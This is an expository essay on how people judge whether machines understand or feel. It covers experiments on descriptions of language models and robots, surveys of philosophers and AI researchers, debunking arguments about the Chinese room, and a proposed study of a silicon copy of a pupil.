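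The companion video raised ratings for cognitive capacities, such as knowing and reasoning, to 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and ratings for emotional capacities to 2.15, compared with 1.62. Ratings for bodily states such as tiredness barely differed, at 1.14 and 1.12. The video had mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the overall effect remained when the researchers left those five out, so people weren't just repeating what they had heard.

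The machine video is the closest thing in these experiments to a mechanistic description of a real system, and it didn't lower the ratings. For emotions and bodily states, this may be because the ratings were already near the bottom of the scale, but the cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall. Participants may have already known that a chatbot is a program, and so learned little from the video that would change their minds. The effects of the three videos could also have been more alike because all three included the same short account of how the models learn from data. Even so, the result counts against the simple idea that people attribute less of a mind to anything once they hear how it works.

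People who thought more highly of a model's mind didn't necessarily trust it more. Those who watched the companion video trusted the models' answers less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 versus 4.77).

The researchers repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 new people and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had much the same effect. This time they also gave participants factual questions and answers from a fictitious language model. Half of the answers contradicted themselves. On average, people accepted these 62% of the time, but those who had watched the machine video accepted them 57% of the time. A mechanistic description may therefore make people more careful with a machine even if it doesn't change what they think about its mind.

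### Corion feels a breeze

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people about an imaginary office assistant called Corion. The researchers changed the facts about the machine as well as the wording.

In the first, 254 people read a description of Corion as either autonomous or not. The autonomous Corion turns itself on when a breeze cools the room, then gives up its calculations to read about wind and heat. The other Corion stays off until somebody turns it on. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the autonomous version about 30 points higher for sentience, the capacity to sense and feel.

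This roughly fits the agency model, since Corion starts its own actions and readers conclude that it has feelings. But a machine that turns itself on when the room gets cooler must be able to detect the change, and one of the questions about sentience was whether Corion could perceive things with its senses. Some of the increase may therefore come from readers inferring that Corion can sense temperature, not that it has feelings.

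In the second experiment, 256 people read a description of Corion as either sentient or not sentient. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays in a good mood long afterwards. People rated this version about 37 points higher for autonomy than the other, although the researchers had not described it as autonomous. They also rated its mind much higher overall. That is less surprising, because the questions about its mind included whether it had feelings, and participants had just read that it did.

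In the last two experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, participants read about both autonomy and sentience, in all four combinations. Autonomy still raised the ratings for sentience, but only slightly. So people seem to infer one quality from the other mainly when they have been told about only one. Both qualities made people slightly more inclined to think that AI systems deserve moral consideration. Autonomy made people see AI as more of a threat in all three experiments that varied it, but sentience did so in only one of three.

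### Two reports on the same pupil

Suppose a visitor who has never met the silicon classmate reads this report on its morning:

> The processor compared a stored record of day length with one of temperature. The mismatch exceeded a set value. The processor then assembled a question, a motor raised the right arm, and a loudspeaker played the question.

Another visitor reads this one:

> It wrote down that the shortest day comes in December, then stopped and looked back over its notes. It put up its hand and asked why the coldest weeks usually come in January.

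Both reports could be true of the same robot. The first explains the robot's movements by their causes. The second describes the same movements using many of the cues in the agency model, such as looking, moving without being told to and responding to the lesson. Adleberg would expect the second visitor to be more willing to say that the robot has a mind.

The evidence gives some support to this prediction, and more of it concerns the second report than the first. The companion video raised people's ratings of a real system's mind, and the autonomous Corion seemed more sentient than the one that waited for someone to turn it on. But the companion video openly presented language models as having intentions, whereas the second report only describes what the robot did, so the report might have a smaller effect unless the writer added that the robot was puzzled or curious.

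There is less reason to think the first report would lower anyone's opinion of the robot. The machine video had no such effect, and Björnsson and Shepherd's participants were no more doubtful when scientists could predict what the humanoid would do. But their results suggest that the visitor would probably be less willing to call the robot conscious if the report added that it would ask the same question every time someone replayed the lesson.

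It is less certain what either visitor would say about understanding. The closest questions in the companion study were about knowing and reasoning, and the companion video raised those ratings by about half a point out of seven. The increase would probably be similar if the visitors were asked whether the robot understood the seasons. But even after the companion video, people gave language models only 2.15 out of 7 for emotional capacities. For the lesson on grief, then, a friendlier report probably wouldn't convince many visitors that the robot knows how a bereaved boy feels.

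Tom's classmates, unlike the visitors, had heard the robot's questions all year before anyone showed them a circuit diagram. Adleberg thinks a mechanistic description has more influence when people meet it first, so it should affect the class less than the visitors. None of these experiments varied the order. But in the second companion study, people who watched the companion video and then used the fictitious model's answers rated language models lower for cognitive capacities than people who only watched the video (5.41 against 5.83). Experience of a machine can apparently weaken the effect of a flattering description. However, the model in that study was wrong half the time, while the class has spent the year with a robot that is right as often as Tom.

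## Why people given the same case disagree

People can disagree about a machine because they have heard different descriptions of it, but they also disagree when they have read the same one. The 28 people who judged Huebner's robot with a processor all read the same story, and there was no clear majority on whether the robot felt happy.

Suppose Maya and Ben have sat next to the silicon classmate all year. Ben thinks it understood the lesson on the seasons, and Maya thinks it didn't. They might disagree about what "understand" means, what the classmate is like inside, or how much its behaviour shows. They need to find out which, because what would settle one disagreement may not help with another.

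### What "understand" means

Ben says the robot can explain the seasons to anyone who asks, and Maya agrees. But she says it never has the moment when everything suddenly makes sense. When Ben asks why it would need one, Maya says that moment is what understanding is.

They already agree about what the copy can do, so more tests won't help them. They could each try describing what it can do, how it does it and whether it feels anything, without using the word "understand". If they agreed on all of that, they would only be disagreeing about which of these things to call understanding.

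The choice of word can still matter in practice. If the school wants the copy to help younger pupils with physics, it needs to know whether the copy can explain physics. If the school wants it to talk to a bereaved pupil, Maya's question about feeling may be more relevant. The school can ask either question directly without using the word.

### What the copy is like inside

On another day, Maya says the robot is just finding the right answer in an enormous list. Ben says it can't be, because he has watched it work things out on paper. Maya replies that he has only seen it write things on paper, not work them out.

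This time they agree that looking up answers in a list isn't understanding, so an engineer could settle the matter by opening the copy to see how it works. But if Maya doubts that the copy feels anything, a complete circuit diagram may not change her mind. She and Ben would first need a well-supported theory of which physical systems have experiences. McClelland objects that all the evidence for the existing theories comes from organisms.

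They may also be imagining different machines. The story of the lesson describes only how the copy behaves, so Ben could be picturing a neuron-level replica while Maya pictures something more like a recording. Each could be right about the machine they have in mind, and a fuller description would end the argument.

### How much behaviour shows

Ben's last argument is that nobody could have asked the question about January without understanding the lesson. "Tom couldn't have," says Maya. "But they built this thing to do whatever Tom does, so of course it asked."

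Ben and Maya disagree about how likely a machine that didn't understand would be to ask that question, though neither claims to know what is inside the copy. Suppose they both start by giving the copy a 50% chance of understanding and are certain that a machine that understood would ask. Ben thinks a machine that didn't understand would ask only one time in a hundred, so he should now be 99% sure that the copy understood. Maya thinks such a machine would ask half the time, so she should be only 67% sure.

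They could also agree about the strength of the evidence and still reach very different conclusions. If Maya accepted Ben's figure of one in a hundred but had started out 99% sure that the copy didn't understand, the question about January would leave her only about 50% sure that it did.

Ben and Maya could make progress by checking how often machines pass such tests without understanding. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores by relying on words such as "not", which gives Ben a reason to be less confident. If engineers kept finding good internal models in machines that answered unfamiliar questions well, Maya should become less doubtful. But this requires an independent way to check whether a machine understands. No such check exists for experience, so if that is what Maya means by understanding, nobody can say how often the tests are wrong.

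Maya's point about copying also applies to language models. An essay from Closer To Truth discusses how far we should rely on behaviour when we attribute minds. It credits Schwitzgebel and Pober with the point that these models' apparently sophisticated behaviour derives from ours. If a system learned the outward signs of understanding from people who understood, those signs may be weaker evidence that it understands than if it had developed them on its own. Maya is right to be cautious about the classmate if the engineers copied only what Tom says and does. But if they also copied the states that lead him to say it, the classmate asks about January for the same reasons as Tom.

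### How philosophers divide

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey that 1,785 philosophers completed in October and November 2020. About a thousand of them answered a question on whether the Chinese room understands. Of these, 67.1% accepted or leaned towards the view that it doesn't, and 17.8% the view that it does.

The philosophers could answer only "understands" or "doesn't understand", so the result doesn't show why they disagreed. One might have said no because the man knows no Chinese, another because understanding requires experience, and a third because a rulebook couldn't contain the right sort of model.

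Philosophers were more open to conscious machines. When asked which groups have at least some conscious members, 39.2% accepted future AI systems and 26.8% rejected them, while 3.4% accepted the AI systems of 2020 and 82.4% rejected them. Someone can consistently think that a future AI could be conscious and that the Chinese room understands nothing. Searle himself allowed that a silicon machine might think, as long as it did more than run a program.

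Bourget and Chalmers also calculated how strongly answers were related, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Philosophers who thought AI could be conscious were more likely to think that a person would survive *mind uploading*, the replacement of their brain by a digital emulation (0.36). Those who accepted *dualism*, roughly the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical, were less likely to say that the room understands (−0.35). The second relationship is moderate and accounts for only about 12% of the variation in answers.

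The link with dualism isn't logically necessary. Chalmers accepts that a headache may be something more than the brain's organisation, but argues that silicon Tom would have headaches too.

The paper's list of the strongest correlations, which ends at about 0.35, doesn't include one between functionalism and views on the Chinese room, though one might expect functionalism to matter at least as much as dualism. A third of philosophers (33.0%) accepted functionalism about consciousness, nearly twice as many as said that the room understands. Although not exactly the same people answered both questions, many functionalists must have declined to say it understands. They may have thought that a program for answering questions about stories lacks the organisation of a Chinese speaker's mind.

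Among those who took a side, 40.2% of specialists in the philosophy of cognitive science said that the room understands, compared with 18.9% of other philosophers. Studying the mind scientifically may have changed the specialists' views, or the subject may have attracted people who already thought of the mind as a kind of computer. Bourget and Chalmers say that they can't tell which from their data.

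Participants in the British experiments on awareness rated machines differently when they were also asked about consciousness. Bourget and Chalmers looked for a similar effect among philosophers by comparing those who saw the Chinese room question before the one about conscious beings with those who saw it afterwards. They found no significant difference. Many of the philosophers had probably made up their minds about the room years earlier.

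The survey was done two years before ChatGPT came out, so its 3.4% figure is a poor guide to what philosophers think of today's systems. The Chinese room result is less likely to be out of date, because the answers in Searle's story were already perfect.

### Researchers who build the machines

In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed language-processing researchers, who split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Two researchers could expect the same abilities from future models and still give opposite answers because they disagreed about what counts as nontrivial.

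People disagree about more than words. According to Mitchell and Krakauer, researchers who credit language models with understanding point to the quality of the models' text and their scores on standard tests. Some add that a word gets its meaning from how it relates to other words and ideas, which a model could learn from text. Their opponents reply that a model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle. They also warn of the *Eliza effect* (named after the chatbot ELIZA), people's tendency to see understanding in a machine that shows even the faintest sign of humanlike language or behaviour.

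Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether large language models build anything like the concepts people use and, if they don't, whether an enormous number of statistical associations could give them abilities equivalent to human understanding. Better ways of examining the models could answer the first question. The second is partly about how to define understanding, because a machine with all the abilities and none of the concepts would understand on the ability-based account but not on the model-based one.

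Michael and colleagues also asked researchers to guess how their peers would answer. The researchers greatly overestimated how useful their peers thought standard tests were. Those who doubted that a high score showed much may have had more peers who agreed with them than they realised.

### What AI researchers and the public expect

Later surveys asked about experience instead of understanding. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, in February and March 2025. The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability that a computer system with subjective experience would exist by a given date.

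| Group | Year of survey | Near future | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Dreksler and colleagues) | 1% | 25% by 2034 | 70% |
| US adults (Dreksler and colleagues) | 5% | 30% by 2034 | 60% |
| Digital-minds experts (Caviola and Saad) | 4.5% | 20% by 2030 | 65% |

The 25% in the first row is the median researcher's estimate of the probability, not the share of researchers who expected it to happen. The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Caviola and Saad asked only about systems whose lives could go well or badly for them at least roughly as much as a human's can. They also warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

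AI researchers and the public gave similar answers on average, but people within each group disagreed widely. When asked how likely it is that machines will have experiences by 2100, AI researchers gave an average of 61% and the public 58%. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, was about 35 percentage points in both groups. Knowing that someone is an AI researcher therefore does little to predict their answer.

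Researchers and the public differed on whether AI would ever have subjective experience. On average, the public gave a 37% chance that it never would, and the researchers gave 29%.

They also disagreed about what behaviour shows. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. Most AI researchers didn't think it necessary for any of the tasks on the list. If an AI seemed to be an excellent therapist, someone who thought the job required subjective experience would have to conclude either that the AI had it or that the AI wasn't really doing the job. A typical researcher could accept that the AI was an excellent therapist without concluding anything about what it felt.

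The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey thought brain simulations were the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience in principle, though they expected systems based on machine learning to have it first. So they seem to care about what is inside a machine as well as what it does. They also expected a minority of systems without experience to claim to have it, and a minority of systems with experience to deny it. If they are right, asking the machine won't settle the argument. They expected the public to remain divided.

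### People who use chatbots

For *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 US residents about ChatGPT. University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reports that two-thirds of them thought such tools had some degree of consciousness. The two-thirds include everyone who allowed some possibility that ChatGPT has experiences, so the figure can be consistent with the low probabilities in the table. Someone who put the chance at 5%, like the median US adult in 2024, could be among them.

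People who used ChatGPT more often were more willing to attribute experiences to it. Using it may have made them more willing, or people who already saw it as having a mind may have enjoyed talking to it more.

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) separates judgements about a model's experience, such as its emotions, from judgements about its intelligence, such as its ability to reason and plan. Ben could therefore be impressed by how well a chatbot explains physics without being more inclined to think it feels something.

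### Some people see more in a robot than others

In *The Awareness Attribution Scale* (Sarda Gou, Marchesi and colleagues, 2026), 200 Italians rated a rock, a dog, a humanoid robot and a human from 1 to 5 on 14 statements, including "can think about an idea" and "knows that it has its own identity". The human averaged 4.90, the dog 3.77, the robot 2.68 and the rock 1.16.

People disagreed most about the robot. Its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the dog, 0.33 for the rock and 0.19 for the human. Ratings of the human and the rock were so close to the ends of the scale that they had little room to vary, but this doesn't explain why people disagreed more about the robot than about the dog.

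Participants' answers about the robot were also correlated. Those who said that it could think about an idea were more likely to say that it could remember what it did in the past. This could be because some people see human traits in machines more readily than others do, though some people may simply be more inclined to agree with statements. If Ben sees human traits in machines more readily than Maya does, they could watch the same robot raise its hand and form different impressions of it.

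### Children and smart speakers

Age affects how people think about talking machines. Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of AI Mind*, showed 57 adults a video in which a man called Scotty tells Paisia that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". In another room, he tells a second Paisia that it is "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". He then goes back to the first Paisia and asks for his favourite song. Both Paisias are women in one version of the video and smart speakers in the other.

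Most adults expected the first woman to play the first song, since she hadn't heard what Scotty said in the other room. But they expected the first speaker to play the second song, as if the two devices shared a memory. The 131 children aged three to eight who watched the videos treated the speakers like people. By age five, they expected each speaker to remember only what Scotty had told it. The oldest children with connected speakers at home may have been starting to answer as adults do, but the evidence wasn't conclusive.

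The children and adults had different ideas about how the speakers work, and someone could correct the children by explaining that the devices are connected. The experiment doesn't show that either group thinks a speaker believes anything. An adult may expect both speakers to play the same song for the same reason they expect two phones to show the same calendar.

Dietz and colleagues also describe a study by Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir of children aged four to eleven. The children thought that the voice assistant Alexa could think and feel but not get hungry, and that a robot vacuum cleaner could have physical experiences but no thoughts. In this and similar studies, older children tended to see machines as less like people than younger children did. A class of six-year-olds might therefore be more likely than Tom's class of fourteen-year-olds to say that the robot understood the lecture.

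### Culture and religion

The Italians in the awareness study ranked the human, dog, robot and rock in the same order as participants in the original English study. This is only weak evidence that culture makes little difference, since two groups could agree on the order and still disagree about how much awareness a robot has. Sarda Gou and colleagues note that other research has found that people in different countries see robots differently, but that these differences don't always fit the stereotype that some cultures like robots more.

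Religion could matter because someone who thinks understanding requires a soul has a reason to deny that the copy understands, however well it does in the exam. The clearest figures are for philosophers, not the general public. Philosophers who believed in God were more likely to be dualists (0.43), and specialists in the philosophy of religion were slightly less likely to say that the Chinese room understands (−0.15). But a believer might think God could give a machine a soul, and an atheist might agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand.

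If Maya objects to the copy because she thinks it has no soul, opening it up won't change her mind. Ben would have to ask her why she thinks Tom has a soul, and whether her reasons also apply to the copy.

### Do intuitions differ between groups?

The philosopher Joshua Knobe, one of the researchers behind the experiments on companies' feelings, thinks differences between groups have received too much attention. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), he cites 30 studies in which an unexpected pattern found in one group also appeared in another.

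Some of his examples are about knowledge. In a *Gettier case*, someone has good reasons for a true belief but is right only by luck, as when a person reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Edouard Machery and his colleagues presented two such cases to people in four cultures, and people in all four tended to deny that the character had knowledge.

In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe also describes an experiment with children aged three to five. A boy called Andy brings home a frog, knowing that it will upset his friend Janine or, in another version, make her happy, but not caring how she feels. Most three-year-olds couldn't grasp that he didn't care. Four-year-olds began to grasp it, and were already more likely to say that he upset her on purpose than that he made her happy on purpose.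 Adults judge similar cases in the same way.

In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2021), a reply to Knobe's 2019 paper, Stephen Stich and Machery argue that his account is "seriously mistaken" and rests on a misleading picture of the research. Downes, in *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, quotes their count of 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report demographic differences in intuitions. Knobe responds that many of these studies are about personality or ways of thinking, not culture, age or gender.

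Counting the studies on each side can't settle this, because the same result can support both. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 70% in another said the robot didn't understand the lesson. With a large enough sample, the difference would be statistically significant, and Stich and Machery could add it to their list. But Knobe could point out that most people in both countries gave the same answer. They would need to agree on how large a difference must be to matter.

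Knobe accepts more variation in intuitions than the title of his 2019 paper suggests. He agrees that intuitions vary with people's personality and how they think, that philosophers sometimes judge cases differently from everyone else, and that some differences between cultures are real. He suggests that culture may have more influence on subjects that parents discuss with their children, such as morality and religion, than on puzzles like the stopped clock. None of these examples is about machines, but children hear a lot about robots from films and from their parents, and many hear about souls too. By his reasoning, then, intuitions about the silicon classmate could vary more between cultures than intuitions about knowledge do.

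Even if Knobe is right that groups are mostly alike, people within a group can still disagree. Maya and Ben are the same age, go to the same school and have watched the same robot all year. In the example of the two countries, four people in ten in the first country disagree with their neighbours, and the similarity between the countries doesn't explain why.

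## Whether the experiments tell us anything about the machine

Suppose an engineer shows Maya a circuit diagram of her robot classmate. She says it confirms that the robot never understood the lesson on the seasons, and Ben tells her she only thinks so because she has been looking at circuits. He may be right about why she thinks it, but she can answer that a circuit diagram should affect her opinion.

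Ben is using a *debunking argument*, which tries to show that a judgement is poor evidence because something irrelevant to its truth produces it. In 2013 Adleberg used one against the intuitions behind the Chinese room, Block's tiny people and several other thought experiments:

1. Describing a system mechanistically, by showing how its parts cause its behaviour, influences our intuitions about whether it could be conscious.
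2. Whether someone describes a system that way is irrelevant to whether it is conscious.
3. So our intuitions about systems described that way are not a reliable sign of whether they are conscious.

She compares these intuitions to moral judgements that people make while they feel disgusted. In a 2008 study by Schnall and three colleagues, people were more likely to disapprove of characters in a story if there was a foul smell around. The smell had nothing to do with what the characters did, so anyone who notices the smell should trust their disapproval less.

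The argument is about consciousness, and applying it to understanding takes a further step. Adleberg finds it plausible that people deny the Chinese room understands Chinese because they already feel it isn't conscious. Nobody has tested this, and Huebner's participants attributed beliefs to a robot more readily than pain. If people think of understanding as they think of belief, a mechanistic description might affect their judgements about consciousness but not those about understanding.

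### Does the description change the judgement?

There is only weak evidence that mechanistic descriptions make people less willing to attribute a mind. In the study that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, the machine video didn't lower people's ratings. Chen and colleagues also found that people who watched any of the three videos were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47 out of 7), though their ratings were not significantly higher on average. Maya doubted the robot before she saw the diagram and is surer now, which may be a similar effect.

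The size of the influence matters too. Suppose 30 pupils hear a story about the copy's morning, and 20 of them say the copy didn't understand. Another 30 see the diagram, and 22 of them say the same. Even if the diagram caused that difference, it accounts for only about two of the 22 answers. The other 20 need a different explanation, which might be that the pupils had a good reason for their answer.

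One could also object that philosophers judge imaginary cases better than other people do. Timothy Williamson argues that they are experts at thought experiments, as scientists are at laboratory ones. Adleberg replies that she knows of no evidence that philosophers have different intuitions about consciousness, but Sytsma and Machery had already found philosophers much more doubtful than other people that the robot Jimmy saw red. This difference doesn't show that philosophers' intuitions are more accurate, and Adleberg points out that the theories they already hold may bias them.

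### Is the description irrelevant?

Adleberg's best reason for thinking so is that we could describe anyone mechanistically, including Tom. The seventeenth-century philosopher Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until we could walk into it as we walk into a mill. Inside, he wrote, we would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. Davidson did the reverse in his story about Swampman, starting with a collection of particles and then having it move into his house and chat with his friends. Adleberg notes that people don't lose consciousness when we think of them as mills, so our intuitions must depend on how we think of the system and not on the system itself.

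This shows that the style of a description is irrelevant, but the information it gives can still matter. Suppose one engineer reports that the classmate finds each answer in an enormous list of stored replies. Another reports that it has internal states for speed, time and distance, which combine according to the formula for falling bodies. Both reports are equally mechanistic, but on the model-based account of understanding, the first should make Maya less inclined to think the classmate understands, and the second should make her more inclined to think so. If both reports put her off equally because they mention circuits, she is making the mistake that Adleberg describes.

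Some researchers use findings about the inner workings of language models as evidence for machine understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such findings make it hard to see the models as merely retrieving memorised fragments of their training text. Instead, the models may use a hierarchy of mechanisms, some much more sophisticated than others.

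People also disagree about whether the classmate's material is irrelevant. Someone who thinks that feelings depend on living tissue will say we need to know that it has silicon chips. A debunking argument that treats the chips as irrelevant, like the bad smell, therefore assumes that this view is false. Adleberg's argument avoids this problem if it concerns only the style of the description, because nobody thinks that a robot's mind depends on how an engineer writes a report.

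Searle claims that the man in the room understands no Chinese and that nothing else there does either. Adleberg's argument threatens only the second claim, because the man would know he didn't understand Chinese however anyone described the room. Searle describes the room from the inside, as a man handling bits of paper. Adleberg suggests that readers might have credited the room with a mind more easily if he had described only its conversations.

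### Things made of parts

Maya's reaction to the diagram could have a different cause. *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind* (Barnett, 2008) starts from the observation that a pair of people can't be conscious. You and I might each feel a pinch, but it seems absurd that the pair itself could feel one too.

Barnett then asks why a pair of people seems unable to be conscious. The number of parts doesn't seem to be the reason, because the whole population of the world seems no better a candidate than a pair. Nor does it seem to matter that the parts are themselves conscious, because a pair of carrots seems just as incapable of feeling anything. The reason might instead be that the two people aren't connected in the right way. To test this, Barnett imagines shrinking the philosophers Descartes and Hobbes and training them to do the jobs of the two halves of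 the mathematician Fermat's brain. When someone pinches Fermat's arm, the two philosophers make his mouth say "Stop that!", but Barnett still finds it absurd that the pair could feel the pinch.

A brain has billions of parts in a complicated structure, so these explanations might work in combination even if none works alone. To test this, Barnett imagines looking at an ordinary person through magical goggles that show smaller and smaller parts, until the body resembles a galaxy of stars. The person hasn't changed, but Barnett finds the idea that this system of particles is conscious as absurd as the idea of a conscious galaxy. He concludes that our naive conception of a conscious being requires it to be *simple*, meaning it has no parts.

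On this explanation, the Chinese room seems not to understand because it consists of a man and a set of rules. We feel that such a pair can't be conscious and that only something conscious can understand. Adleberg says that Barnett rejects the principle that conscious beings must be simple, that is, have no parts. Adleberg himself leaves open whether the principle is true. He argues that anyone who thinks we are made of parts has to reject it, and therefore has to give up the intuitions that rest on it.

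Block admitted that a brain, like a head full of tiny people, doesn't seem a likely place for experience. But he said we can ignore that feeling about brains because we know that creatures with brains have experiences. We don't know this about a head full of tiny people, so he thought we could still trust our doubts about it. Barnett replies that if the same general feeling produces both doubts, and we know it misleads us about brains, we can't go on trusting it about the tiny people.

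Adleberg prefers her own explanation, that we resist attributing consciousness to things we don't see as agents. She cites the experiment in which people treated a group of shapes moving together as one character with desires, although the group plainly had parts. She also mentions the candlestick in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*. We see it as a single thing whether it stands on a table or dances, so seeing it as simple can't explain why it seems conscious only when it dances. Her explanation can, because that is when we see it as an agent.

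These examples show that Barnett's explanation is incomplete, but not that it is wrong. He says a thing must seem simple for us to think of it as conscious, not that seeming simple is enough, so he can accept that the candlestick on the table seems lifeless. Adleberg admits that viewers may have seen each group of shapes as a single object. Barnett could also say that they imagined one being controlling the whole group, much as he thinks we imagine a conscious being occupying a piece of furniture in a Disney film. Mills (2020), in *Consciousness and Topology*, discusses Rory Madden's alternative suggestion that perhaps we expect a conscious being to be roughly all in one piece, but don't mind if the piece has parts.

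None of these explanations gives Maya a good reason to distinguish the classmate from Tom. Each is a single connected body, acts like an agent, and has billions of parts. If the circuit diagram troubles her only because it shows so many parts, an anatomical chart should make her doubt Tom's understanding too.

### Mistakes in both directions

People also see minds where there are none. McLaughlin and Rose describe how European courts once put animals on trial. In 1457 a court convicted a sow of murdering a child but acquitted her piglets because they were too immature to make informed choices. More recently, soldiers have risked their lives to save bomb-detecting robots they had become attached to, though they may not have thought the robots had minds.

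According to McLaughlin and Rose, eyes, faces, humanlike voices and lifelike movement all affect our first reactions to robots. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites a finding that people also see more consciousness in a system when it expresses emotions of its own or reflects on its own thinking. The paper proposes showing people the same language model through four different interfaces. If their estimates of how likely it is to be conscious differ sharply, the difference must come from how people attribute consciousness, because the model hasn't changed.

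Ben's opinion is therefore no more reliable than Maya's. Seeing the diagram may have made her trust the robot less, but its voice and eyes may have made him trust it more.

Adleberg compares our ways of thinking about mechanisms and minds to a microphone and an infrared detector that share one power source. The detector is off while the microphone is on, so we can't use it then to tell whether there is any infrared light. The comparison describes well what might be wrong with Maya's judgement. But it also suggests that the detector is accurate when it is on, whereas our way of thinking about minds can be triggered even by triangles moving across a screen.

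Some of what impresses Ben is relevant, however. When the robot works out how long a ball would take to fall under half the usual gravity, its answer is evidence that it understands, but its friendly voice isn't. Fluent speech is some evidence, because saying something clearly often requires knowing what to say, but a machine can also be fluent and wrong. A fair judge would imagine the same answer in a flat voice or in handwriting, and ask whether it was still impressive.

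Once we discount the unreliable intuitions on both sides, the probability that the robot understands depends on the other evidence, such as its answers to unfamiliar questions and what engineers find when they examine how it produces them. Discounting the intuitions doesn't by itself make that probability 50%.

### In defence of ordinary judgement

McLaughlin and Rose accept that ordinary people can be wrong about robots, but they don't think we can ignore what people believe when forming a theory of consciousness. We can't tell from a definition which physical things have feelings, so they think the best we can do is look for a theory that fits both the physical facts and our considered judgements, and makes better sense of the world as a whole than its rivals do. Most of their participants denied that a robot would feel what a living thing with the same behaviour feels. They therefore think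 anyone who says behaviour is enough for feeling has to show why people are wrong.

They also connect their results with John Stuart Mill's 1865 explanation of how we know that other people have feelings. Mill's two reasons were that other people have bodies like his and that they behave as he does when he has feelings. The silicon classmate behaves like Tom but doesn't have a body like his. People who doubt that it feels anything may therefore be using the same reasoning that convinces them their neighbours have feelings.

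But Mill could observe the connection between a body and feelings only in himself. His own case can't show whether feelings need living cells or only parts that work together as his did, because he had both. His reasoning gives us some grounds to be less sure that the classmate has feelings than that Tom does, but no grounds to deny that the classmate has them.

McLaughlin and Rose don't accept everything their participants said, either. More people attributed sensations to the Venus flytrap than to the robot baby, yet McLaughlin and Rose see no reason to think that a flytrap feels anything. They can consistently reject the judgements about the plant and accept those about the robot, but then they need a reason other than popular opinion for choosing which judgements to keep.

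A stronger defence is available if the question is about understanding, because ordinary usage helps to fix what "understand" means. If nearly all English speakers knew everything about the classmate and said that it understood the seasons, it is hard to see how they could all be misusing the word. Reuter makes the related point that philosophical theories of pain and emotion start from ordinary concepts and need a justification for departing from them. Similarly, McLaughlin and Rose want AI researchers who use "thinking" in a special sense to say so.

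This defence depends on the speakers knowing everything about the classmate. People's use of the word "gold" helps to determine what counts as gold, but a whole town can still mistake pyrite for gold. In the same way, people could use "understand" correctly and still be wrong about a particular robot because they don't know that it contains a list of stored replies. Participants in experiments usually know only a paragraph or two about the machine they are judging.

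The way we use the word "understand" may also leave the question open. In their paper on machine understanding, Chen and colleagues note that philosophers often start with the commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. Accounts of understanding soon diverge from there, and they allow that the word may have several senses. We learned the word from people like Tom, who can usually explain what they understand, have a decent mental model of it and have felt it make sense. Learning it that way need not have settled whether it applies to a robot that could explain a lecture and have a decent model of it but might never feel it make sense.

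### What a poll can find out

Experiments on everyday judgements can help separate different senses of "understand". If people readily said that the robot classmate could explain the seasons but hesitated to say that it understood them, they would be requiring more for understanding than the ability to explain, and researchers could try to find out what.

Experiments can also check claims about what is obvious to everyone. Many philosophers think that nobody can hallucinate a pain, because if you seem to feel a pain, you have one. Reuter describes a study in which people read about Jenny, who has taken an antidepressant and suddenly feels as if there is a pain in her ankle. Sixty-five percent of participants said it was possible she had merely hallucinated it. Other researchers have since found that people's views about pain depend strongly on the context, so the result doesn't show that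 people have a single, settled view. But it does make it hard for philosophers to present their own view as common sense.

Finally, experiments can expose irrelevant influences, which is how anyone would find out whether Ben is right about Maya and the diagram.

The experiments can't detect understanding. Reuter says that experiments of this kind aren't meant to confirm or refute scientific theories of consciousness. Polling 10,000 people instead of 100 gives a more precise measure of opinion but adds no information about the robot. A teacher who has asked the robot unexpected questions all year is in a better position to judge than the people in a poll. But her opinion is worth having because of the robot's answers, which she can write down for other people to check.

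### An experiment on the silicon classmate

Earlier experiments often changed several things at once. The robot baby, for example, differed from the real one in its material and in how its insides worked. A new experiment could vary these separately. Every participant would read that engineers had made a copy of Tom, that it had spent the year in his class, and that it did everything there that he would do. The rest of the story would vary:

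| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Material | Living cells, or silicon chips |
| Account of the insides | None, a working model that connects speed, time and distance, or a list of stored replies |
| Statement to judge | The copy can explain why the ball speeds up, it understands why, or it feels something when it works out why |

This makes eighteen combinations. Each participant would read one story and judge one statement, because the British experiments on awareness suggest that asking about consciousness can change people's answers to another question. Participants who got no account of the insides would read an equally long passage about the classroom. Both versions of the material describe a copy, so doubts about copies in general wouldn't be mistaken for doubts about silicon.

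Two more groups would judge whether Tom himself understood, one after reading only about his behaviour and the other after also reading how his neurons produce it. With 100 people in each of the twenty groups, comparing two groups would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70% agreement.

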